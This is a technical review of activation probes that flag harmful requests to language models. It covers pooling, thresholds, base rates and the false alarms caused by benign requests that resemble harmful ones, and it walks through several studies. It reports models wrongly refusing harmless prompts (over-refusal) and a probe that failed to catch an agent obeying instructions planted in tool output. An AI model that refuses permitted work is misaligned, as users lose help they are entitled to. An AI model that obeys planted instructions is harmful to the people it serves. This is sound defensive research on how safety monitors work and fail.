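# Ensembles and calibration for activation probes when benign inputs resemble harmful ones

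## What activation probes do and how their errors are measured

An activation probe is a small classifier that scores a language model's internal state for one concept, such as harmful intent. Developers attach probes to deployed models to catch misuse. When a request scores above a set level, the system can refuse it, pass it to a slower, more thorough classifier, or queue it for a human reviewer. Researchers have also built probes for deception, refusals and conversations in which a mistake could do serious damage.

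Probes still raise false alarms on benign requests that resemble harmful ones. A security analyst asking how a piece of malware spreads uses most of the same words as someone who wants to spread it, and a probe may give both requests the same high score. Researchers have tried to fix this by using several groups of example inputs to describe the concept the probe detects, by combining several detectors, and by learning a better rule for turning scores into decisions. No standard method has emerged, and the papers use different models, different data and often different names for the same thing.

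### From a prompt to a score

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers each. The paper uses only layer 31, chosen by cross-validation. Using a single layer from somewhere in the middle is common.

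A prompt of 200 tokens yields 200 activations at the chosen layer, and the probe must reduce them to one score, a step called pooling. The simplest rule averages the activations over all tokens. Another keeps a single position, usually the last, because an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so no earlier position can reflect the whole request. The last position can be either the last token of the user's instruction or the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that follows the instruction and opens the model's reply. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared the two in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. Scores from the template position largely followed the model's own decision to refuse, while scores from the instruction position were mostly independent of it.

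Maximum pooling comes in two versions that are easy to confuse. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) takes the maximum over tokens separately for each coordinate of the activation vector, then scores the resulting vector. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for deceptive reports by AI agents, scores every token first and keeps the highest score. For a linear probe, averaging gives the same result in either order, because the average of the scores equals the score of the average, but taking the maximum can give different results. For example, if two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, the token scores are 1 and −1, so the highest is 1, but the coordinate-wise maximum is (1, 1), which scores 0.

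How a probe combines its token scores has a large effect on its errors. Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe with averaging missed 99% of cyber-attack requests buried in long blocks of code. Taking the maximum causes false alarms on long prompts, because each extra token is another chance of a high score. One of their maximum-based probes flagged 82% of long benign prompts. McKenzie and colleagues, who worked with much shorter conversations, got their best results from rules that use every token and consistently poor results from the last token alone.

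Once pooling has produced a single vector $x$, the mean-difference probe scores it with almost no training. Let $\mu_H$ be the average pooled vector over a set of harmful examples and $\mu_B$ the average over benign ones. Then

$$w = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_B \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = w \cdot x .$$

The vector $w$ points from the benign average towards the harmful average, and the score measures how far along that line a new input lies. Llorente-Saguer fitted such probes from 100 examples per class. The method uses only the two averages and ignores how widely the examples spread around them. If both classes spread equally in every direction, this loses nothing, and the probe is equivalent to Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method. Real activations may not meet that condition.

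A logistic probe learns its weights from the labels instead:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With label $y = 1$ for harmful and $y = 0$ for benign, training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(x_i) + (1 - y_i) \log(1 - p(x_i)) \,\big],$$

a penalty that grows steeply when the probe is confidently wrong. Most implementations add a second penalty on large weights, because with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples a probe can fit accidents of the training set. Both kinds of probe draw a flat boundary through the space of activations; they differ in where they put it.

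Everything in the mean-difference formula depends on which examples went into the two averages. A labelled group of inputs whose activations serve as a reference in this way is an anchor set (other papers speak of reference sets, centroids or prototypes). Latent Guard, a monitor that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, shows the idea plainly. As Mishra and colleagues reconstruct it, the anchor sets are 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered. With $\mu_\ell^{+}$ and $\mu_\ell^{-}$ for the averages of the two sets at layer $\ell$, and $h_\ell$ for the new request's activation there, the score is

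$$\frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \big[ \cos(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{+}) - \cos(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{-}) \big].$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Latent Guard flags a request when its cosine with the harmful anchor set, averaged over the layers, is at least as high as its cosine with the harmless set.

An ensemble combines the scores or decisions of several detectors into one. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026), a study of probes on closely matched requests, includes an ensemble that averages the scores of three copies of a small neural network, each trained from a different random starting point.

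### Why developers use probes

Probes are attractive mainly because they require little extra computation. A model already computes the activations when it answers a request, so a probe adds only the scoring step. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe with averaging takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while prompting a second copy of Llama-3.3-70B to judge the same conversation takes roughly 140 billion. Running a probe requires access to the activations, which a model's operator has but an outside customer usually does not. A probe on the prompt also finishes before the model writes the first word of its reply. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their findings informed the misuse probes now running in Gemini.

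A second, weaker argument for probes is that activations might contain more information about a request than a text classifier can get from its wording. Mishra and colleagues tested this on reworded prompts across 15 models. At the instruction token, their linear probes did about as well as text classifiers trained on the same examples. At least for detecting harm in a prompt, the solid reason to use probes is therefore that they need little compute.

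### Thresholds and error rates

The system flags an input when its score is above a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful inputs that the system flags. The false-positive rate (FPR), which Schwarz calls the false-block rate, is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

To compare detectors without committing to a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one, with ties counted as half:

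$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S_H > S_B) + \tfrac{1}{2} \Pr(S_H = S_B).$$

A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 benign inputs score above every harmful input and the other 950 score below every harmful input. The AUROC is then 0.95. If the operator can tolerate an FPR of only 1%, or 10 false alarms, the threshold has to sit among the highest benign scores, above every harmful input, and the TPR is zero. The AUROC is still high because it averages over all pairs of benign and harmful inputs, and the 50 top-scoring benign inputs make up a small share of those pairs, even though they determine where the threshold can go. Benign requests that resemble harmful ones are the most likely to score this high.

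Measured results show a milder form of this pattern. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on outside data, but the best one caught 43% of high-stakes cases at 1% FPR. The best language-model classifier in their comparison caught 55%, so the problem is not limited to probes. Llorente-Saguer reports the same problem with ShieldGemma, a separately trained safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, which reached an AUROC of 0.939 but caught 30% of harmful requests at 1% FPR.

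In the most extreme case, Gao (2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*) used a probe to monitor an AI agent for signs that it would obey malicious instructions planted in the output of its tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions. Gao labels this result as having insufficient support because the plan called for at least 40 such cases, but two more would hardly change the detection rate.

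Even a respectable pair of error rates can produce mostly false flags, because harmful requests are rare. Take 1,000,000 requests of which 100 are harmful, and a probe with 90% TPR and 1% FPR. It flags 90 of the harmful requests. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign ones, which is 9,999. Of the 10,089 flags, under 1% are correct. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of requests is harmful,

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi}{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \pi)} .$$

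Raising the TPR barely reduces the share of flags that are wrong. A probe that caught all 100 harmful requests would still be wrong in 99 flags out of 100. For half the flags to be correct at 90% TPR, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.009%, roughly 110 times lower.

Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged requests. Refusing them all turns away 9,999 legitimate users to stop 90 bad ones, while sending them to a second classifier uses some extra computation. McKenzie and colleagues think a false positive rate of 20–40% could be acceptable for a first filter that passes flagged requests to a second classifier, but not where a false alarm directly affects the user.

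A monitor may check an agent many times in one task, which makes a false alarm more likely. If a benign task involves $n$ independent checks, each with probability $p$ of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is $1 - (1-p)^n$. Gao calculates that a 5% rate per check becomes 40% over ten checks and 64% over twenty. Real checks on one task are seldom independent, and the chance grows more slowly when false alarms cluster on the same tasks.

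Calibration means fitting a map from scores to probabilities that match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of inputs with a calibrated score of 0.8 turn out to be harmful. A logistic probe's output looks like a probability, but it may not match observed frequencies on new data. McKenzie and colleagues found their own probes imperfectly calibrated, and used the median score instead of 0.5 as the point where a probe was least certain. A probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign examples also produces scores that reflect a base rate of one half, while the rate in real traffic might be one in ten thousand. Choosing the cut-off is a separate step called threshold setting, although many papers use "calibration" for both.

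### The usual test requests

Much of this research uses the same few public datasets. AdvBench contains 520 direct requests for something harmful. Alpaca contains everyday instructions for an assistant, which researchers treat as benign. A probe that separates the two may not have learned anything about harm, because the datasets differ in many other ways. Llorente-Saguer noticed that AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop, while prompts in the version of Alpaca he used almost never do. A classifier that used only the final punctuation mark reached an AUROC above 0.99. He removed the punctuation before fitting his probes, but differences in topic and tone are harder to eliminate.

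*XSTest* (2023) provides a harder benign set of 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon. Its purpose was to expose chat models that refuse harmless questions because of a trigger word, and probe researchers have since borrowed it. The set is too small to measure low FPRs precisely. One false flag among 250 prompts is an FPR of 0.4%, and Schwarz's 95% interval for a probe with no false flags extends to 1.5%, which would mean about 15,000 false flags in the base-rate example.

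XSTest prompts are one type of hard negative, a benign input that resembles harmful inputs in topic, wording or activations. Other hard negatives share both subject matter and wording with harmful inputs. Kramár and colleagues had security experts collect benign requests of this type, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software. At the same threshold, their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of these hard negatives. An FPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which benign inputs it was measured on.

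Matched pairs test probes on harmful and benign requests that share a topic and have a similar form, such as adapting a malicious program for unauthorised use and analysing it during an authorised investigation. Schwarz fitted mean-difference probes for five models on AdvBench and Alpaca. The probes separated held-out AdvBench requests from XSTest prompts with AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. At thresholds fixed in advance, they flagged at most 1.2% of the XSTest prompts but between 69% and 99% of the benign requests in 70 matched pairs.

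## Why benign inputs close to a harmful concept score high

The safe prompts in XSTest and the benign requests in matched pairs are both hard negatives, but they resemble harmful requests in different ways. The kind of resemblance determines whether a better probe could fix the error.

### Three kinds of closeness

Some benign requests share words with harmful ones but use them in another sense. XSTest contains safe prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and unsafe counterparts such as "How can I kill a person?" The model's activations for "How can I kill a" are identical in both prompts, so they can reflect the difference in meaning only on the words that follow. If a probe uses the highest token score as the prompt's score and "kill" alone scores above the threshold, the probe flags both prompts. Probes that score text as it streams in can react to keywords in this way.

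Other benign requests share a topic with harmful ones but ask for a different action. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, give the example of a request to translate "How do you synthesise chlorine gas at home?" into French. The request contains the whole dangerous question, but the user wants it translated, not answered. Schwarz's matched pairs are mostly of this type, and so is the request to explain the Equifax breach. The benign and harmful texts differ, so their activations differ too. A probe can separate them if the activations represent the requested action and the probe gives it enough weight.

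In the hardest cases, the benign and the harmful request are word for word the same. A company's security engineer and an intruder may both ask for a script that scans a range of network addresses for open ports. The engineer has permission and the intruder does not, but the text is silent on this. No probe can tell these two requests apart, and no combination of probes can either. To see why, let $t$ be the text and let $h(t)$ stand for every activation that the model computes from it, at all layers and token positions. An ensemble of $K$ detectors computes the scores $g_1(h(t)), \dots, g_K(h(t))$ and merges them by some rule $C$:

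$$S(t) = C\big(g_1(h(t)), \dots, g_K(h(t))\big).$$

If two requests have the same text, they have the same $h(t)$, so every detector gives them the same score and so does the ensemble. This holds for any number of detectors, any choice of layers or anchor sets, and any combining rule. On a test set in which every text appears once with a harmful sender and once with a benign one, the two groups have the same scores, so the TPR equals the FPR at every threshold and the AUROC is 0.5.

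Calibration cannot separate identical texts either, but it can make their shared score match the fraction sent with harmful intent. Suppose 1,000 people send the port-scanning request and 20 of them are intruders. A perfectly calibrated probe gives all 1,000 requests a score of 0.02, so any threshold flags either all of them or none.

To do better, the operator needs information from outside the text, such as a verified record that the user administers the network. If the system adds that record to the prompt, the texts are no longer identical and the argument no longer applies. A user's own claim to be authorised is much weaker evidence. It changes the activations, and a probe can respond to it, but an intruder can type the same claim, which makes the texts identical again.

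### A two-number example

Requests that share only a topic with harmful ones pose a different problem, because a probe can misclassify them even when the activations contain all the information needed to classify them correctly.

Suppose an activation has just two coordinates. The topic coordinate is high for subjects that often come up in harmful requests. The action coordinate is positive when the requested action is harmful and negative when it is not. The harmful training requests average (3, 1), and everyday requests of the kind found in Alpaca average (0, −1). Leaving out the division by its length, the direction of the mean-difference probe is

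$$w = (3, 1) - (0, -1) = (3, 2),$$

so the score is three times the topic coordinate plus twice the action coordinate.

| Request | Topic | Action | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical harmful request | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Everyday request | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign request on a harmful topic | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| Harmful request on an everyday topic | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The natural threshold is the midpoint between the two averages, which is 4.5. The benign request on a harmful topic scores 7, so the probe flags it, even though its action coordinate is the same as an everyday request's. The harmful request on an everyday topic scores 2, so the probe misses it. No threshold can correct both mistakes, because the benign request scores higher than the harmful one.

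Topic accounts for 9 of the 13 points between the typical harmful request and the everyday one. It has this much weight because the training groups differ more in topic than in action, and because topic predicted the training labels perfectly. Every harmful example had a high topic coordinate and every benign example had a low one. Adding thousands more examples of the same two types would not change the direction.

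Switching to another linear method may not help either. A support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. If every training example equals its group's average, the support vector machine and a logistic probe with a penalty on large weights both give the direction (3, 2) and the threshold 4.5.

Scoring by the action coordinate alone would classify all four requests correctly. In this example, the activations contain the distinction, but the probe gives it too little weight. Real activations have thousands of unlabeled coordinates, and experiments are needed to determine whether they contain such a clean signal for the requested action.

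The same arithmetic applies to words with both a harmful and a benign meaning. The request to kill a Python process has an action coordinate of −1, and the probe flags it if its topic coordinate exceeds about 2.2. Whether that happens depends on how much of the violent sense of "kill" remains in the pooled activation.

### Tests with altered prompts

Real probes make both mistakes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines on last-layer, last-token activations from seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate one public set of harmful requests from one public set of benign ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same two sets.

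The probes missed most of the harmful requests in other datasets. After training on Alpaca and one of two collections of harmful prompts, they caught between 0.4% and 43% of the requests in AdvBench and at most 31% of those in HarmBench, another standard collection. They also flagged 5% to 21% of the benign instructions in the Dolly dataset. One possible cause is that the harmful training prompts were mostly questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would miss harmful commands and flag benign questions. These figures come from a fixed decision boundary, so the probes may have ranked harmful prompts above benign ones more reliably than the figures suggest.

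Wang and colleagues then investigated what the probes had learned, first by comparing them with naive Bayes classifiers. These much simpler classifiers count single words or short runs of words and add up the evidence each provides for the harmful or benign class. They had no access to the language model, yet they reached accuracies between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The usual datasets are therefore so easy to separate by vocabulary that high accuracy on them is not evidence that a probe detects harm. The comparison does not prove that the probes rely on vocabulary, since two classifiers can both be highly accurate for different reasons.

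The next experiment tested the probes more directly by removing the harmful content from prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced dangerous terms with harmless ones while preserving the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should call these cleaned prompts benign. Across three models, four harmful datasets and two benign ones, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful.

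The sentence frame alone was thus enough to keep most prompts above the threshold. This suggests that the form of a request can raise its score, as well as its topic and action, which are the only features in the two-number example. The dangerous words may still have affected the scores. The experiment counted only decisions, so a drop in score from 11 to 7 would count as no change.

The cleaned prompts are also strange, because GPT-4o was instructed to write replacements that sound or look like the original, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Few users write such sentences, so the share of them that a probe flags is a poor estimate of the probe's FPR on real traffic.

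Paraphrasing gave further evidence that a prompt's form affects its score. GPT-4o rewrote the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts in different sentence patterns while keeping their harmless content. The probes correctly classified 83–100% of the paraphrases as benign, up from 21–37% for the original cleaned prompts. However, the experiment did not include harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way. If the probes classified those as benign too, the improvement would show only that the paraphrases no longer resembled the harmful training set, and the probes would miss reworded attacks.

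Wang and colleagues looked for trigger words by running the probes on the safe prompts in XSTest, and found FPRs between 40% and 80%. They did not add alarming words to ordinary requests, so the result cannot separate the effect of a word like "kill" from that of the sentence around it. A cleaner test would compare each prompt with a copy that changes only the trigger word.

These FPRs are also far above Schwarz's 1.2% on the same benign prompts. The two studies used different kinds of probe and different methods of setting the threshold, and either difference could account for much of the gap. An FPR on XSTest is specific to the probe, its training set and its threshold.

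The failures persisted when Wang and colleagues changed the design of the probe. Probes on the first, middle and last layers caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench after training on other data. Logistic regression and a small neural network also misjudged most of the cleaned prompts, and base models, which have had no chat training, gave similar results to chat models. Ensembles may not fix these failures, because detectors that learned the same shortcut from the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

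Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the models themselves understand harm. When they asked three of the models whether prompts from two benign and two harmful datasets were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts. But these were easy datasets, on which counting words also works well. The test did not include the cleaned prompts or XSTest, so it doesn't show whether the models would have judged the hard cases correctly.

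### Probes trained on hard negatives

Wang and colleagues trained their probes with only everyday requests as benign examples. Two later studies trained probes on XSTest itself, where alarming words appear in both classes and so no longer predict the label.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted logistic probes to four base models, mainly to test whether the probes still work on later versions of each model. These were the chat version and a distilled version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text from a stronger model. The probes did still work, with AUROC changes between −0.015 and +0.053 on two test sets. Tsatsos also measured how much the probes detect beyond wording, which is more relevant to hard negatives.

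Tsatsos grouped each type of safe prompt in XSTest with its unsafe counterpart and tested each probe on a group excluded from its training, so a probe could not succeed by having seen, for example, other prompts about killing processes. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on these unseen types, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. So the activations contain information about harm that is hard to get from the wording, and even a linear probe can use it if trained on suitable examples.

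Much of this advantage disappeared on prompts from another source. OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too much, includes 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that its moderation process judged safe, and 655 that it judged toxic. On these prompts, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier. At the default threshold, a predicted probability of 0.5, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding benign ones and at most 3% of Alpaca instructions. As in the two-number example, benign requests on alarming subjects fell between the other two groups. When Tsatsos applied the probes to the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68% of the harmful-sounding benign prompts.

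Some of these false alarms may be labelling errors, since the labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process rather than an independent check. Still, training on one type of hard negative evidently gives limited protection against false alarms on another. Many safe prompts in XSTest just use a violent word in a harmless sense, so a probe can learn to classify them correctly without learning much about benign requests on dangerous subjects.

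*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) compared easy and hard negatives at every layer of two chat models. In the easy condition, the probes had to separate AdvBench from Alpaca, and in the hard condition, they had to separate the unsafe from the safe prompts in XSTest. Prompt length alone partly separates the classes in the easy condition, where a classifier using only length reached an AUROC of 0.688, compared with 0.534 on XSTest.

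In English, the probes were almost perfect with both easy and hard negatives, with AUROCs of at least 0.997, but at different depths. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the best layer was 13 for easy negatives and 23 for hard ones. In Aya-Expanse-8B, which has 32, it was 3 for easy negatives and 20 for hard ones. This fits the idea that a model can represent topic and style early but needs more processing to represent what is being requested. An operator who chose the layer using easy negatives could therefore pick one that separates hard negatives poorly from harmful inputs. The exact layer numbers are somewhat uncertain, because when the AUROC rounds to 1.000, the best layer may be only trivially better than the others.

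Balani and Panda's near-perfect result on English XSTest also looks too good next to the 0.878 to 0.931 that Tsatsos found. They describe ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which would let prompts of the same type appear in both training and test data. They also took activations from the end of the chat template, where Mishra and colleagues found that scores largely track whether the model will refuse. If the models refused most of the unsafe prompts and answered most of the safe ones, a probe could score well by predicting refusals.

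The difference between easy and hard negatives was clearest in other languages. Balani and Panda machine-translated the prompts into nine languages and applied the English probes without retraining. With easy negatives, the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B was at least 0.977 in all nine. With hard negatives, it was 0.993 in French and 0.931 in Hindi, but 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. The Amharic result is close to guessing, and a developer who tested only with easy negatives would have missed it. Aya showed a similar pattern.

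Bad translation could explain part of the decline. To check, the researchers translated the prompts back into English and measured their overlap with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same overlap, yet the gap between easy and hard negatives was 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese, so overall translation quality cannot be the whole explanation. But the check does not show whether the contrast between safe and unsafe prompts survived translation. A sentence about killing a process may turn into one about literal killing if the target language has no such idiom, making the "safe" label wrong. Losses also tended to be larger in languages whose words the model splits into many tokens, but nine languages are too few to tell whether the splitting or a shortage of training text is responsible.

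### What the activations represent

If language models do represent harm separately from alarming wording, a probe's errors depend on where it takes its activations and what it learned from. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the paper that introduced Latent Guard, using harmless prompts that a model refuses and harmful ones that it answers. In three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they computed one average activation for correctly refused harmful prompts and another for correctly answered harmless ones, then checked which average the mishandled prompts were closer to.

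At the last token of the user's instruction, activations for harmless prompts that the model refused were mostly closer to the average for harmless prompts. At the end of the chat template, they were closer to the average for refused harmful prompts. Harmful prompts that the model answered showed the reverse pattern. So the activation at the end of the instruction seems mainly to represent whether the request is harmful, while the one at the end of the template seems mainly to represent whether the model will refuse.

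When Zhao and colleagues removed the template tokens that follow the instruction, Llama 3's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 96% to 59%, so refusal depended partly on the template. A probe at the end of the template will therefore tend to flag the same benign inputs that the model wrongly refuses. Moving the probe to the end of the instruction may remove some of these false positives.

Latent Guard's results support this. Using activations from the end of the instruction, it correctly classified 100%, 78.5% and 91.6% of the XSTest prompts that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 had wrongly refused. Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier, correctly classified 84.4%, 50% and 50% of the same prompts. But Latent Guard caught only 59.3% of the harmful requests that Llama 3 had answered and 54.6% of those that Qwen2 had answered. Part of its success on harmless prompts may come from a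 tendency to give low scores to prompts that a model mishandles. XSTest also tests mainly for misleading words, so these results provide little evidence about harmless requests on the same topic as harmful ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what a probe can detect. They took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction and added it to the activations of harmless requests, a technique called steering. To separate harm from refusal, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". This reverses the usual pattern, because a harmful request now calls for agreement and a harmless one for a "No" that resembles a refusal. Steering with the harmfulness difference changed the answers on harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", but steering with the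 corresponding difference from the end of the template generally left them at "No".

This is good evidence that the two directions do different things in the model, but it does not establish that the harmfulness direction represents only harm. In the two-number example, the same intervention adds (3, 2) to the everyday request at (0, −1), which moves it to (3, 1), the average harmful request. This changes both topic and action, so we cannot tell from the model's new answer which change caused it. A direction can change the model's judgement of harm and still give topic too much weight when a probe uses it to score requests.

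In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) plotted last-token activations across layers for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts that models often refuse, projected onto the two directions of greatest variation. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the two groups were visibly distinct at layer 13 and overlapped increasingly in later layers. In the 13-billion-parameter version, they were distinct at layer 14. This convergence would make sense if the later layers prepare the reply, because the model tends to refuse both groups.

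Such plots are weak evidence on their own. A probe uses thousands of dimensions, so it can easily separate some groups that overlap in two. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so groups that look distinct may differ for reasons other than harm. The pattern also does not match the results of Balani and Panda, whose probes separated hard negatives best at layers 20 and 23. The studies used different models, prompts and measures, so there is no general rule yet for how deep to place a probe.

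Separately from the overlap, Chen and colleagues studied why safety training leads models to refuse harmless prompts. Training a model to refuse harmful prompts produces parameter updates that are similar to one another and add up. The researchers derived a condition under which such an update also makes the model more likely to refuse a harmless but alarming prompt, and it held for 70% to 84% of the prompts they checked. Because the condition concerns how likely the model is to refuse, not how close the prompts lie in its activations, it matters most for probes at the end of the chat template, where scores tend to follow refusal.

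Maskey and colleagues studied requests that combine a harmless task with alarming content, such as translating a violent sentence or judging its sentiment. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe separated wrongly refused requests of this type from correctly refused harmful ones almost perfectly, beginning at the first layer. Such early separation is a reason for caution, because the model has barely begun to combine the words into a meaning at that point. The researchers warn that the probe may have picked up differences in wording between their source datasets. They also had only 48 wrongly refused requests and 75 harmful ones.

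Their more useful finding is that activations in the middle layers grouped mainly by task. A wrongly refused translation request lay among other translation requests, a short distance from those the model had answered. The direction from answered to refused requests also varied between tasks. The evidence is limited, since all 48 wrongly refused requests came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis. If the pattern holds more widely, the benign requests that a probe confuses with harmful ones do not form a single group, and their average activation may not be close to any of them.

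## Why correct ranking does not give a usable threshold

A probe can score every harmful request above a benign request on the same topic and still have no good threshold. In the two-number example, for instance, the probe's score is three times the topic coordinate plus twice the action coordinate. Suppose it scores two matched pairs of requests, one about malware with a topic coordinate of 3 and one about picking locks with a topic coordinate of 1. In each pair, the harmful request has an action coordinate of 1 and the benign request has −1.

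| Pair | Harmful request | Benign request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware | 11 | 7 |
| Picking locks | 5 | 1 |

In both pairs, the probe scores the harmful request 4 points higher than the benign one. Catching both harmful requests requires a threshold below 5, which also flags the benign malware request, which scores 7. Clearing both benign requests requires a threshold of at least 7, which misses the harmful request about locks. Every threshold therefore gets at least one of the four requests wrong.

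Pair ranking is the share of pairs in which the harmful request scores higher than its benign partner, with ties counted as half. Here it is 1. The AUROC compares each harmful request with every benign request, including those from other pairs. Here it is 0.75, because in one of the four comparisons the harmful request about locks scores below the benign one about malware. In deployment, a request arrives without a partner, and the system compares its score with a fixed number. A high pair ranking is therefore weak evidence that a threshold will work well.

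A simple statistical model shows how far apart the two measures can get. Suppose both requests in a pair share a topic effect, which varies between pairs with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The harmful request scores $d$ points higher on average, and each request also varies on its own with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. If all this variation follows normal distributions,

$$\text{pair ranking} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_e}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_t^2)}}\right),$$

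where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The topic effect cancels within a pair, so it does not appear in the first formula. In the second it does not cancel, and the AUROC sinks towards 0.5 as topics vary more, however well the probe orders the pairs.

### The design of the Entanglement Wall study

The most detailed test of thresholds on matched pairs is *The Entanglement Wall*, which Schwarz posted in July 2026 and later revised. It covers five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B. For each model, Schwarz took the maximum of each activation coordinate over the tokens in a request, then fitted a mean-difference probe on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests.

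Another 100 requests from each dataset determined the layer and the threshold. The threshold was the fifth percentile of the 100 harmful scores, so that the probe would catch about 95% of similar requests. Benign scores were not used to set it. This is reasonable on the training datasets, where the two classes barely overlap, but it does not limit the FPR on other datasets.

Schwarz then applied the probes and thresholds, unchanged, to 450 matched pairs in four separate cohorts of 70, 120, 217 and 43 pairs. A developer who builds a probe from public data and deploys it on real traffic is in much the same position. Schwarz used the 70-pair cohort as the main test and the other three to check whether its results replicated.

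Language models wrote the pairs. For the main cohort, a local copy of Qwen 2.5 32B, which is also one of the tested models, wrote requests of 20 to 38 words. Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand and counted a request as harmful only if fulfilling it would materially help someone cause harm. Requests to translate, label or investigate dangerous material did not qualify. In the main cohort, Schwarz did the initial review without knowing which request the generator had intended as harmful.

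Schwarz is the study's only author, and no second person labelled the requests. As a partial check, a language model relabelled all 900 requests without seeing the original labels, and its labels matched 94% of them. Dropping the pairs with a direct disagreement changed no AUROC by more than 0.023 and no FPR by more than 1.4 percentage points. Mislabelled requests are therefore unlikely to explain the main results, although a person and a language model could make the same mistakes.

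The automated judge rated the pairs as less closely matched. It found the same topic in 93% of its assessments but the same form of request in only 72%. A classifier can learn differences in form instead of harm, which matters most for the probes trained on the pairs.

The Llama model and the smaller Qwen model were community versions that their publishers had altered to weaken refusal. The alteration probably had little effect on how well the probes rank requests. Llorente-Saguer compared chat models with versions altered this way and found AUROC differences of at most 0.003, though in models of only about 1 billion parameters and on easier data.

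### Results at the original thresholds

The AUROC was at least 0.996 on AdvBench and XSTest but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the 70 matched pairs. The probes still ranked 82.9% to 92.9% of the pairs correctly. They therefore still responded to the difference between harmful and benign requests on the same topic, but some benign requests scored higher than harmful requests from other pairs.

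Benign and harmful scores overlapped more with the Llama probe than with the Qwen 2.5 32B probe. With the Llama probe, 14 of the 70 benign requests scored above the median harmful request, and 17 of the harmful requests scored below the median benign one. With the Qwen probe, the counts were 2 and 4.

Schwarz also tested how much pair ranking depended on comparing requests on the same topic, by randomly exchanging the benign partners within each category of request. Pair ranking fell from 0.829 to 0.712 for Llama and from 0.929 to 0.880 for Qwen 2.5 32B. Chance could plausibly explain the decline for Qwen 2.5 32B, but the declines for the other four models were too large for that. A topic effect would produce this pattern, because a benign request on the same narrow topic is a better baseline for the probe than one from elsewhere in the category.

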